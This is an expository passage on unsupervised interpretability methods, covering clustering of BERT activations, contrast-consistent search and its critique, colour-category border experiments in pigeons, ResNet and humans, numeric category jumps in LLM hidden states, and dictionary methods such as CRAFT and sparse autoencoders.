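On another task, the yes-or-no question was whether a phrase plays any role in the event that a verb describes. The probe formed the equivalent of 18.7 classes for BERT and 22.4 for ELMo, compared with 8.7 in the human scheme. It split the scheme's main roles into smaller groups, which is consistent with the known fact that the meaning of a numbered role in the scheme changes from verb to verb.

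Michael and colleagues describe their test as high in specificity and low in power, meaning that it rarely gives a false positive but can easily miss a category that is there. A probe trained on the label "person" can succeed by picking up a weak pattern in a large space. This probe was not rewarded for separating people from other entities, so a class that matches "person" is good evidence that the distinction is prominent in ELMo. Because the test has low power, the score of .48 for people in BERT is only weak evidence that BERT lacks the category. An ordinary probe trained on the full set of labels averaged .87 across BERT's entity types, compared with about .50 for the unnamed classes, so BERT's activations contained much more information than the classes revealed. The researchers suggest that one possible cause is that BERT breaks rare words, including many names, into pieces.

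The main patterns appeared in all five runs from different random starts. But the study compares classes with annotations and doesn't alter activations, so we don't know whether BERT uses its border at seven.

### A thousand clusters in BERT

Even a yes-or-no label affects which categories appear. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, raised this objection to latent subclass learning and clustered BERT's activations without using a task. They took about 210,000 tokens (single occurrences of words) from news sentences and grouped them separately at each of the model's 12 layers.

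Their program starts with every token as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until 1,000 remain. It uses Ward's rule, which always picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster's centre. For clusters of sizes n and m whose centres are a distance d apart, the added cost is

nm/(n + m) × d²

With the four animals from the first section, merging dolphin and shark increases the within-cluster sum of squares by ½ × 0.16 = 0.08, and so does merging cow and lizard. Joining the two resulting pairs increases it by 1 × 36, so the sea and land pairs merge last.

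The researchers picked 279 of the 1,000 final-layer clusters at random and showed the words and their sentences to three annotators, who judged whether each cluster was meaningful and gave it a label. They found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Agreement between the annotators was substantial (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the definition of "meaningful" was broad enough to include a shared topic, prefix or position in the sentence, which made it easier to find something the words in a cluster had in common.

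Many clusters were finer than the usual linguistic categories. Decimal numbers formed one cluster for percentages and a neighbouring one for sums of money, although a standard part-of-speech scheme gives them all the same tag. Soccer players and baseball players formed separate clusters, as did land, sea and flying animals, much as in the toy example. Other clusters reflected associations in BERT's training data. One grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", and it included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that did not indicate anyone's sex.

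Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. Parts of speech matched the most clusters, at 30%, followed by capitalisation at 23%. Semantic tags matched 10%, and categories from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, matched 4%.

Some of the 70% of BERT's categories that had no match are still familiar to us. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broader classes, the share of matches rose from 30% to 50%. Some clusters had failed to match only because they mixed verb forms, or singular with plural nouns. Others, such as a cluster of compound words, had an obvious description that was missing from the schemes.

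The annotators didn't find the other 36 clusters meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues defined a concept as a group of words with a relation that people can identify, and set the rest aside as "uninterpretable". They acknowledge that BERT may have learned relations that people can't understand. The method formed the clusters without human categories, but people decided which ones counted as concepts. The 36 may be accidents of the clustering, or they may include categories that a label-free method is supposed to find. Human judgement can't settle which, but tests of stability and interventions might.

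The annotators saw only the final layer. For the other layers, the researchers instead used matches with existing schemes, so the results describe how familiar categories change with depth. Clusters of words that share a string of letters were most common at the input and became steadily rarer. Parts of speech matched best in the middle and upper layers, while WordNet's categories matched best near the input. Clusters of words that come first in a sentence were absent at the input and appeared mainly in the last layers.

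### Looking for truth without answers

Other researchers have tried to find one category without labels, the statements that a language model represents as true. Human labels are a special problem here because they record what people believe, and a model may have learned something else. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that uses the logical properties of truth in place of labels.

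Burns and colleagues wrote out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The activations for the two versions differ because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and did the same for "No".

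A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ - (1 - p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second keeps the probe from minimizing the first by outputting 0.5 every time. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of p⁺ and 1 - p⁻. In the first case this is 0.85, which counts as "yes".

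The loss doesn't determine which side is "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. In their tests, the researchers chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. This requires knowing the correct answers, although they describe a way to avoid that in principle.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten collections of questions. Reading the answer from the models' own outputs gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers argued that the method works because few other features of a language model would satisfy the same consistency rule.

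Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rule excludes almost nothing. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a probe for whether the question mentions an animal from a probe for whether the answer is yes.

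Their second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any such probe and any property, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers match the property. Wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with the property, the new probe replaces each probability with one minus itself. The proof needs a corrected version of the loss because the original loss favours low probabilities. For example, it is 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but 0.02 for 0.1 and 0.8. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ wherever the answer disagrees with the property would also reverse those answers, without changing the original loss.

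These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that a linear probe can take that form or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The first task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, 50%. Over 50 runs that differed only in the probe's random starting values, a substantial number of probes sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" with 100% accuracy, so the category that the method finds can depend on those starting values.

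A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probe predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and so gave wrong answers only about companies. The probe had to classify a new text before she had answered. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given. They did well on all other topics, so the failure was specific to her opinion.

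The consistency rule seems to contribute little even without distractions. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and takes the direction of greatest variance in the difference between the paired activations. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The measured 71.2% may still be correct, but it is better explained by truth, or something closely related to it, often being the most prominent remaining difference between the pairs. A probe trained on the correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the distractions had not erased the information.

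The experiments don't establish exactly what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues note that the "Alice" direction may only track whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matches the word at the end of the prompt. They also accept that a better method could avoid distractions as crude as "Banana". But they expect the deeper problem to remain, because a language model is also likely to represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns has suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

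### Recurring states in newer models

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, applied clustering to newer models, including the eight-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3. Inspired by how people break a stream of sound or images into familiar units, they look for "chunks", which are regions of activation space where a network's activations repeatedly fall. They describe three methods that use different amounts of human labelling.

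One method for small networks needs no labels. It sorts each neuron's activity into a few levels, writes each activation as a string of those levels, and repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other. In a small network trained on sequences with a repeating pattern, ABCD, the recurring strings matched the pattern. The states also affected the output, since replacing the network's state with the one for a different letter changed its prediction to match.

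For large models, their main method uses labels. To find the chunk for "cheese", they average the activations over occurrences of the word, keep the neurons that stay close to their average, and set a maximum distance from it. A new activation within that distance counts as "cheese". This is a labelled probe with a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. Setting the chosen neurons to their "cheese" values steered LLaMA-3 towards writing about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. The chunk also detected the word better than the best-matching features of a sparse autoencoder, although they used the labels to build the chunk and only to choose among the autoencoder's features.

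Their third method does without labels on large models. It learns a dictionary of 2,000 vectors for each layer of LLaMA-3 by minimising

-(average over activations X of the highest cosine similarity between X and any dictionary vector)

Each activation has 4,096 numbers. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so the method clusters activations by direction. Wu and colleagues ran the model on Jane Austen's *Emma* and found that commas and adjectives activated similar chunks in early layers and different ones in later layers. To interpret the chunks, they correlated them with parts of speech, which reintroduces human categories, as in the BERT study. The interventions on LLaMA-3 that they describe use the labelled word chunks, so they don't show that the 2,000 chunks the program found by itself affect the model's output.

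### What data, distance and number decide

A clustering program can only group what people give it. Dalvi and colleagues began with about five million tokens, but their method compares every pair, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for just 200,000 tokens. To reduce the number, they dropped grammatical words such as "the" and "of", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. The average cluster has 210 tokens, and because no remaining word occurs more than ten times, a cluster of that size must contain at least 21 different words. This helps explain why so many clusters look like categories rather than single words. Because the filter removed the most common English words, the study doesn't show how BERT groups them. Similarly, clustering chunks from *Emma* can't reveal a category for computer code, even if that category is important to LLaMA-3.

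The choice of distance measure determines which differences count. Take the dolphin at (3, 0.2), the cow at (-3, 0.2), and a new point at (30, 2), in the dolphin's direction but ten times as far out. The new point is identical to the dolphin by cosine similarity, but by ordinary distance it is 27 units from the dolphin, while the cow is only 6 units from the dolphin. Ward's rule also favours compact clusters, and BERT's activations may not form them. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new tokens to the cluster with the nearest centre, the results were inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. They had to train a classifier instead.

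The choice of how many clusters to make can create arbitrary borders. If a program has to divide the four animals into three groups, it must split either the sea pair or the land pair, although both pairs are equally close. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard ways of choosing the number and found neither reliable. They settled on 1,000 because it avoided very large and very small clusters. Their annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful after merging with their nearest neighbour in the tree, so a smaller number would also have produced sensible categories. The choice of 32 classes in latent subclass learning matters less, because the probe can leave some of them almost empty, and Michael and colleagues got similar results with more. Contrast-consistent search allows only two groups. Its loss penalises a probability of one half, so training pushes the probe to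 assign questions to one group or the other, even though the model may have no answer to some of them.

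## Experiments borrowed from animal and human perception research

Researchers who study colour vision in animals also have to distinguish a subject's own category borders from those their method creates. They can't ask a pigeon whether green and yellow are different kinds of colour, and if they train it to peck one key for green and another for yellow, its pecks may only reflect the training. They have therefore designed experiments in which they train the animal on arbitrarily chosen colours and draw their evidence from how it responds to all the others.

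### A border that stays put

Wright and Cumming (1971), in *Color-naming functions for the pigeon*, trained six pigeons to match coloured lights. A light appeared on the middle of three keys, and the bird had to peck the side key that matched it. Sometimes the middle key showed a wavelength that matched neither side key, and the bird had to choose one anyway. The researchers treated the wavelength at which the bird's choices switched from one training colour to another as a border between hues. When they repeated the experiment with different training colours, the birds' choices switched at about the same wavelengths.

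A small calculation shows why this is informative. Suppose hues are numbered from 0 to 100 and a bird picks the training colour that looks closest. With training hues of 20 and 40, it switches at 30, and if the researchers move both hues up by 6, the switch also moves up by 6. Now suppose the bird's internal response rises by one unit per hue, except for a sudden jump of 10 units at hue 33. Hue 20 then produces a response of 20, and hue 40 a response of 50. The halfway response, 35, falls inside the jump, so the bird switches at 33.

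| Training hues | Switch without a jump | Switch with a jump at 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 34 | 24 | 29 |
| 20 and 40 | 30 | 33 |
| 26 and 46 | 36 | 33 |
| 34 and 54 | 44 | 44 |

The switch stays at 33 as long as the midpoint of the training hues is within 5 of it, a distance equal to half the size of the jump. A stable border therefore marks a place where the subject's response changes faster than the experimenter's scale does. With a bigger jump, the training colours can move further before the border moves.

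### Seven borders in an object-recognition network

Fifty years later, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues ran much the same test on a neural network (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, 2022). They used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. They replaced its final layer, which chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, with a new layer that had only a few outputs, and froze the rest of the network. They then trained the new layer on pictures of the word "color" on a grey background. Each output stood for a narrow band of hue. The bands were evenly spaced around the hue circle and together covered a fifth of it.

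The new layer is a linear probe with the bands as its labels. These labels are arbitrary, and the researchers cared less about how well the probe learned them than about how it classified the hues outside the bands. They tested it on 6,000 pictures, 60 for each of 100 steps around the hue circle, and noted the most common answer at each step. The probe assigned most hues outside the bands to a neighbouring band. The researchers recorded a border wherever the most common answer changed.

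They then moved all the bands slightly, trained another new layer and tested again, for 150 positions in all. Nobody knew how many categories to expect, so they did this with every number of bands from four to nine, which made 900 output layers. When they added up the borders from all these layers, the borders clustered, and a peak-finding program picked out seven places around the circle. Borders that simply followed the bands would have been spread fairly evenly. Three larger versions of ResNet had borders in similar places.

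The borders moved slightly, so the researchers measured how stable they were. Using the results for seven bands, they compared the classifications from every pair of output layers and found the sideways shift that best aligned them. These shifts should be close to zero if the borders are fixed, and spread evenly up to seven steps in either direction if the borders move with the bands. For comparison, the researchers trained a new network on the seven colour categories and simulated borders that moved with the bands. The object-recognition network's shifts overlapped 74% with those of the colour-trained network and 48% with those of the simulation, and differed significantly from both. By this measure, the object-recognition network's colours are closer to categories than to a continuum, but have some features of a continuum.

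### Borders that speed up learning

The second test relied on categorical perception, the effect in which two stimuli are easier to tell apart when a category border lies between them. Researchers often measure this effect in people by reaction time. A network has no equivalent of reaction time, so de Vries and colleagues measured how quickly a new output layer could learn.

A genetic algorithm started with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, it defined a class between every two neighbouring borders, using two narrow bands of hue, one just inside each border. An output layer should learn quickly to put both bands in the same class if the network treats the whole stretch between the borders as one category, and more slowly if a real border runs between the bands. The algorithm therefore trained each layer only briefly and ranked the border sets by accuracy. It kept the ten best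 sets and made 90 new ones by recombining borders from the better-ranked sets.

After 40 generations the program had settled on one arrangement, and the researchers ran it 12 times. The borders agreed closely with those from the first test, except for the one between green and turquoise, where the first test had found no sharp peak. Because the researchers told the program to look for seven borders, the result confirms their positions but not their number.

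De Vries and colleagues also added words in random colours and a coloured background to their pictures. An output layer then made the fewest errors when its training hues came from the middle of a category, and more as they approached a border. In another test, they coloured line drawings of 14 objects, such as a strawberry, a cow and a submarine, using each colour category for two objects. A newly trained layer usually recognised an object in any colour from its category, and accuracy typically fell steeply when the colour crossed a border. The layer told the two objects in each category apart by their shape.

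### Could the colour scale produce the borders?

The hue circle in these experiments comes from HSV, a way of describing screen colours by hue, saturation and brightness. The circle runs along edges of the cube that contains every mixture of red, green and blue light. Yellow is much lighter than blue on this path, and equal steps don't look equally large to people. A reviewer of *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* asked how the researchers could be sure that these properties had not produced the borders.

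Part of the answer came from changing the stimuli. When de Vries and colleagues varied the lightness of the background and added distracting elements, the borders were similar, though not identical. A different circle of hues also gave categories, with more noise. De Vries and colleagues also tested networks with a different training history on the original hue circle:

| Training | Borders |
|---|---|
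| Naming objects | Seven, mostly stable |
| Telling natural from man-made scenes, using ImageNet photographs | Some stable, but unlike human colour categories |
| Naming objects, with the hues of each photograph shifted at random | None clear |
| None (random weights) | Very unsteady, with some tendency to settle in fixed places |

If the hue circle alone produced the seven borders, the scene network should have them too. The researchers used that network as a control, but its results also show that the method can find stable borders that people don't share. A probe for "red" or "green" could not find those borders.

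The other two controls are harder to interpret. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its slight tendency towards fixed borders must come from the network's design or from the colour scale. Information about hue was of little use to the network trained on random hues, so that network may lack borders because it discards hue rather than because it represents hue as a smooth continuum.

The reviewers also questioned whether object recognition caused the colour categories. De Vries and colleagues had found that clustering the pixel colours in ImageNet gives groups that partly match the seven categories, and they accept that efficient coding of common colours may explain some of the borders. When one reviewer asked how the categories develop from layer to layer, the researchers found that the first layer already reflected them strongly. They suggest this could come from the colours in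 the photographs or from the effect of object training on early layers.

Another reviewer noted that the original manuscript didn't compare the network with any human data, and that the network's only connection to people was the labels on the photographs. Those labels could pass on some human colour categories without including any colour words, if people are more likely to give two objects different names when their colours also have different names. At the editors' request, the researchers weakened their claims, including one that categories can emerge independently of language.

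De Vries and colleagues also chose the hue circle, because it includes most of the vivid colours that people consider typical of their categories. They tried four to nine bands because six of the eleven basic colour terms appear on the circle. More bands might have produced more borders, since a band can reveal a category only if the network assigns some hues to it.

Uneven colour scales are also a problem in research on animals. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained four macaques to remember a colour and then pick it out from four options, drawn from a set of 64 hues. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials. They received a reward only for an exact match, so the training did not teach them any categories. Their mistakes leaned towards peach and teal, which researchers using a standard analysis would interpret as two shared categories.

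Garside and colleagues considered two explanations for the mistakes the monkeys shared. If a monkey has a colour category, it will mistake a colour far from the category's centre for a nearer one more often than the reverse. If the 64 hues are instead unevenly spaced, looking more alike around peach and teal than the researchers intended, the monkey will confuse neighbouring hues equally in both directions. The shared mistakes fitted the second explanation better. One monkey also made mistakes around pea green that ran more in one direction than the other, which suggests that the test can detect a category if there is one. In human data, the researchers found signs of both uneven spacing and categories.

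The border counts for ResNet-18 include no comparable check for lopsided mistakes, so the main evidence that its borders are more than an uneven scale comes from the differently trained networks.

### Human borders under the same test

To answer the criticism that they had no human data, de Vries and colleagues tested ten people, including two co-authors. Each person saw a coloured ring on an iPad and tapped whichever of seven coloured discs looked most similar. The researchers varied the ring over 35 hues and the set of discs over 35 positions, so each person made 1,225 choices.

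The borders again fell in similar places regardless of which discs were available. For both the people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and widest in green. In the researchers' statistical test, the ten people agreed with one another far more than chance would predict. The researchers judged the agreement between people and network by how similar the two patterns were.

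In later work from the same laboratory, human category borders were less stable. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026), Aizenman, Goll and colleagues had people play a game with a green sabre in one hand and a blue one in the other. About 55 cubes a minute flew towards the players, who struck each with the sabre that best matched its stripe. When the researchers shifted the whole range of hues towards blue or green, the point at which people switched sabres shifted about half as far. The same happened with pink and purple.

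Aizenman and colleagues then repeated the game with nine shades of green that have no category border between them. The switching point again moved only part of the way, so a partly stable border isn't enough to show that a category exists. The researchers think people adjust to the range of colours they have recently seen, while fixed reference points, such as a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish, may limit how far they adjust.

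A frozen network can't adjust to recent colours in this way, because the test pictures don't change its weights. But the experiment with greens still shows that it is useful to test a part of the scale where nobody expects a border. De Vries and colleagues couldn't choose such a part in advance because they didn't know where the network's borders would be. An experimenter working with numbers can make a reasonable guess.

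### Jumps at 10 and 100 in language models

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models represent 9 and 10 as further apart than their values would suggest. The study, a preprint by a single independent researcher, covers six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama-3-8B from before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

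Cacioli placed each number from 4 to 20 in several sentences and averaged the activations for each number. The distances between these averages form a dissimilarity matrix, which Cacioli compared with two predictions for numbers x and y:

- smooth: |log x - log y|
- with a jump: |log x - log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits, and no addition otherwise

With natural logarithms, the smooth prediction is that 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart and 9 and 4 are 0.81 apart. In the second prediction, 9 and 10 are 1.11 apart and 9 and 4 are still 0.81 apart, so 9 should be closer to 4 than to 10. The second prediction has the same form as the imaginary pigeon's response, a steady rise with a jump at one point.

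Cacioli scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the measured distances, which depends only on their order. The table shows how much the jump improved the correlation, averaged over the layers in the main analysis. A negative number means the smooth prediction was better. The last column shows how the number of tokens changes between 9 and 10. Tokens are the pieces into which a model's software splits text.

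| Model | At 10 | At 100 | At 150 (control) | Hot/cold | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instructed | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | -0.062 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | -0.069 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | -0.038 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | -0.027 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | -0.009 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | -0.039 | 1 |

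The jump improved the prediction at 10 and at 100 in every layer of the main analysis, in all six models. At 15, the control point for 10, the smooth prediction was better in every model. At the 150 control, however, the jump still helped slightly. Cacioli suggests that the effect of 100 may extend that far.

Two other measurements support a border at 10. After allowing for the difference in logarithms, whether two numbers lie on opposite sides of 10 explains a further 5% to 27% of the variance in distance, depending on the model. The step from 9 to 10 is 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps, compared with about 1.05 times on a logarithmic scale without a jump.

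Cacioli reports that the effect is 3.9 to 12.7 times larger at 100 than at 10 and attributes this to a greater change in format. The comparison is unreliable because the gains have different upper limits. For the instructed Llama model, the smooth prediction reached a correlation of 0.921 around 10, so adding a jump could raise the correlation by at most 0.079 at that layer. Around 100, the smooth prediction's highest correlation was 0.442, which left much more room for improvement.

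### What causes the jump

Four of the models use fewer tokens for 9 than for 10, so their input changes abruptly at the border. The two Llama models use a single token for each of these numbers and still show the jump. Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of tokens strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Llama's gains are the smallest at 10, which fits this conclusion. At 100, however, the Llama models again add no tokens, yet both have larger gains than Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, which doesn't fit it well.

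Cacioli argues that the difference in written length is enough to cause the jump, without any learned category. But a Llama model receives an arbitrary number for each token instead of the written characters. It receives 24 for "9" and 605 for "10", and those numbers don't indicate which numeral is longer. If Llama represents a border at 10, it must have learned that border from how people use numerals in its training text. For instance, many English style guides recommend writing numbers up to nine as words and using numerals from 10, so "9" and "10" may tend to occur in different kinds of sentence. Cacioli also suggests that the models learn the border from patterns in text, so it is hard to attribute the jump to the input format alone.

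Llama's border at 10 is also the least certain. As a control, Cacioli gave the models 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", and told them the order. Nothing distinguished the place corresponding to 10 from any other, yet adding a jump there improved the prediction for the instructed Llama model by 0.012, about half its gain for real numbers. In Mistral, Gemma and Phi, the gain was much larger for real numbers than for invented words. The evidence for Llama is stronger at 100.

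None of the models showed a jump at about 22 degrees Celsius, where Cacioli placed the border between hot and cold. This might mean that a category in language doesn't produce a jump by itself. But Cacioli acknowledges that the border between hot and cold is vague and depends on context. The temperatures also ran from -20 to 100, so minus signs and a third digit changed the format at other points on the scale, which could have hidden a small effect at 22. A pair of categories with a sharp border in language, such as singular and plural, would be a better test.

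### Whether the models report or use the border

Cacioli also asked the models directly, for example whether a number had one digit or two, and swapped the order of the possible answers to cancel any preference for the first. Gemma's answers changed sharply at 10, and Qwen's changed at 11 or 12. Llama, Mistral and Phi showed no border near 10, although their activations had the jump. The base version of Llama can't be tested this way because it wasn't trained to answer questions.

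The question may have been a poor way to test what these models are aware of, so the results don't establish that they have a category they are unaware of. Mistral's answers depended almost entirely on which option came first, and Gemma's border moved by more than two steps between wordings of the question. Only Qwen's border was consistent across all three wordings.

The standard test of categorical perception is whether models compare two numbers more accurately when a category border lies between them. Cacioli planned to run this test, but four models were right at least 99.9% of the time and the other two did no better than chance. Cacioli therefore measured confidence, the gap between a model's scores for the two possible answers. Five of the six models were more confident about pairs on opposite sides of 10 than about equally distant pairs on the same side, with small to medium effects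 of 0.23 to 0.55 standard deviations. Phi, which had the largest jump at 10, showed no reliable difference.

To test whether the jump affects the output, Cacioli pushed the instructed Llama model's activations along a direction while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. The direction came from a probe trained to separate numbers below 10 from the rest. At layer 5, the push changed the model's confidence by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, the change was only 0.018, compared with 0.002, even though the jump is clearer in the middle and later layers. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the clearest pattern isn't the one that most affects the output.

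The direction may not represent the border. The probe separated the 17 numbers perfectly, but that is weak evidence with so few points in thousands of dimensions. As a further check, Cacioli found that the main direction of variation in the activations correlated with the category at 0.83 on average. A direction that only put the numbers from 4 to 20 in order of size, without any jump, would also have a correlation of 0.83. The push may therefore have changed the model's representation of how large the numbers were, which would affect a judgement about size whether or not there is a border at 10.

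The decline in later layers may also be due to how Cacioli set the length of the push. It depended on the size of the probe's weights, and a probe needs smaller weights when the two groups are further apart. If the groups are 2 units apart, the weight is about 0.5, and the push crosses a quarter of the gap. At 4 units, the weight is about 0.25, and the push crosses only a sixteenth. The intervention may therefore have been weakest where the jump was largest. The random pushes had the same length, so this direction still mattered more than a random one at every layer tested.

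### Choosing what to vary

A border that stays in place when the training bands move is better evidence of a network category than an accurate probe or a cluster. De Vries and colleagues changed the labels 900 times and kept finding borders in the same places, which shows stability more directly than any of the clustering studies did. It doesn't show that the network uses the borders to recognise objects, because the researchers trained new output layers and did not alter the activations that feed the original output layer.

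The method also depends on someone choosing a scale along which to vary the input. The hue circle at full saturation and brightness contains no brown, pink, grey, black or white, so the researchers could not have found categories for these colours however often they shifted the bands. Orange and brown differ only in lightness relative to their surroundings, so finding a border between them would require varying lightness. Cacioli's study is narrower still, because it tests for jumps at places chosen beforehand. Cacioli also measured every step between neighbouring numbers, which could reveal an unexpected jump, but only along the number line.

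This method can miss borders between categories, as the four animals from the first section show. Gradually changing a dolphin into a cow would reveal the border between sea and land animals, but not the one between mammals and other animals. Changing the dolphin into a shark would reveal only the second border. Nobody knows which pictures or sentences to place at the two ends of the scale for a network category that no one has thought of.

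## Splitting activations into features without labels

In dictionary methods, a researcher collects activations for a large mixture of inputs, and a program searches for a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt by adding a few of them together. Unlike the experiments with colours and numbers, these methods don't need a scale along which to vary the input.

Dictionaries also avoid a limit of clustering, which usually puts each input in a single group even though most inputs have several properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Clustering needs nine groups to separate all the combinations, and none of them represents "blue" alone. A dictionary needs six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describes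 a blue square as "blue" plus "square". With 20 independent yes-or-no properties, clustering would need about a million groups to separate every combination, while a dictionary would need only 20 directions.

### Matrix factorisation in vision networks

A method called ACE cut photographs into segments and clustered their activations, so each segment could belong to only one cluster. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) later learned small dictionaries for image classifiers instead. They start with the photographs that a network assigns to one class, such as "chain saw", whether or not the network is right. They cut random crops from these and record each crop's activation at one layer.

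With n crops and p numbers per activation, the result is an n-by-p table, A. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

½‖A - UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every direction in one crop. Suppose activations have three numbers and the directions are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activation (2, 1, 5) then contains 2 of the first direction and 1 of the second. No amount can be negative, so the directions can't cancel each other out.

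For "chain saw", the crops where each direction was strongest showed the saw's engine, its blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. The same method gave a plausible explanation for why a network classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential directions were for dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

To measure influence, the researchers multiply the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network on them. The importance of direction i is its total Sobol index:

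Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | every multiplier except i)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the network's output. The index is the share of Y's variance that remains, on average, after fixing all the other multipliers. If Y were 3m₁ + m₂, the indices for m₁ and m₂ would be 0.9 and 0.1. The class score fell faster when Fel and colleagues removed directions in order of this index than when they used the gradient-based ranking of Kim and colleagues.

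A direction can still mix several things. When it does, the researchers take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer, which gives finer directions. They asked 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experts were right 70% of the time for the original directions and 75% for the finer ones. The non-experts went from 61% to 67%, and only their improvement was statistically reliable.

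CRAFT needs no labelled concepts, but people choose the class, and they split a direction when they can't make sense of it. The procedure therefore moves towards groups that people recognise. If a network category seemed incoherent to everyone, people would treat it as a direction that needs more splitting.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once from a broad collection of inputs. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

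f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training minimises a loss of the form

‖x - x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. In the ReLU version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and S is the sum of the strengths. In the TopK version, σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty.

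The four animals from the first section show the difference. Give the dictionary four directions: "sea" (1, 0), "land" (-1, 0), "mammal" (0, 1) and "non-mammal" (0, -1). The dolphin at (3, 0.2) now has two properties at once, 3 of "sea" and 0.2 of "mammal". With λ = 0.2, the ReLU loss for three possible descriptions of the dolphin is:

| "Sea" | "Mammal" | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
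| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The total is lowest when both strengths are slightly too small, which the encoder can achieve with offsets of -0.1. This shrinkage is a known weakness of ReLU SAEs. With λ = 0.5, the best strength for "mammal" is zero, so the distinction disappears.

A TopK SAE with k = 2 describes the dolphin exactly. With k = 1 it keeps only "sea", so it describes the dolphin and the shark identically. If we multiply the second number by 20, as before, it keeps "mammal" instead. SAEs therefore share clustering's assumption that whatever varies most matters most, though a larger k or a smaller penalty weakens the effect of this assumption.

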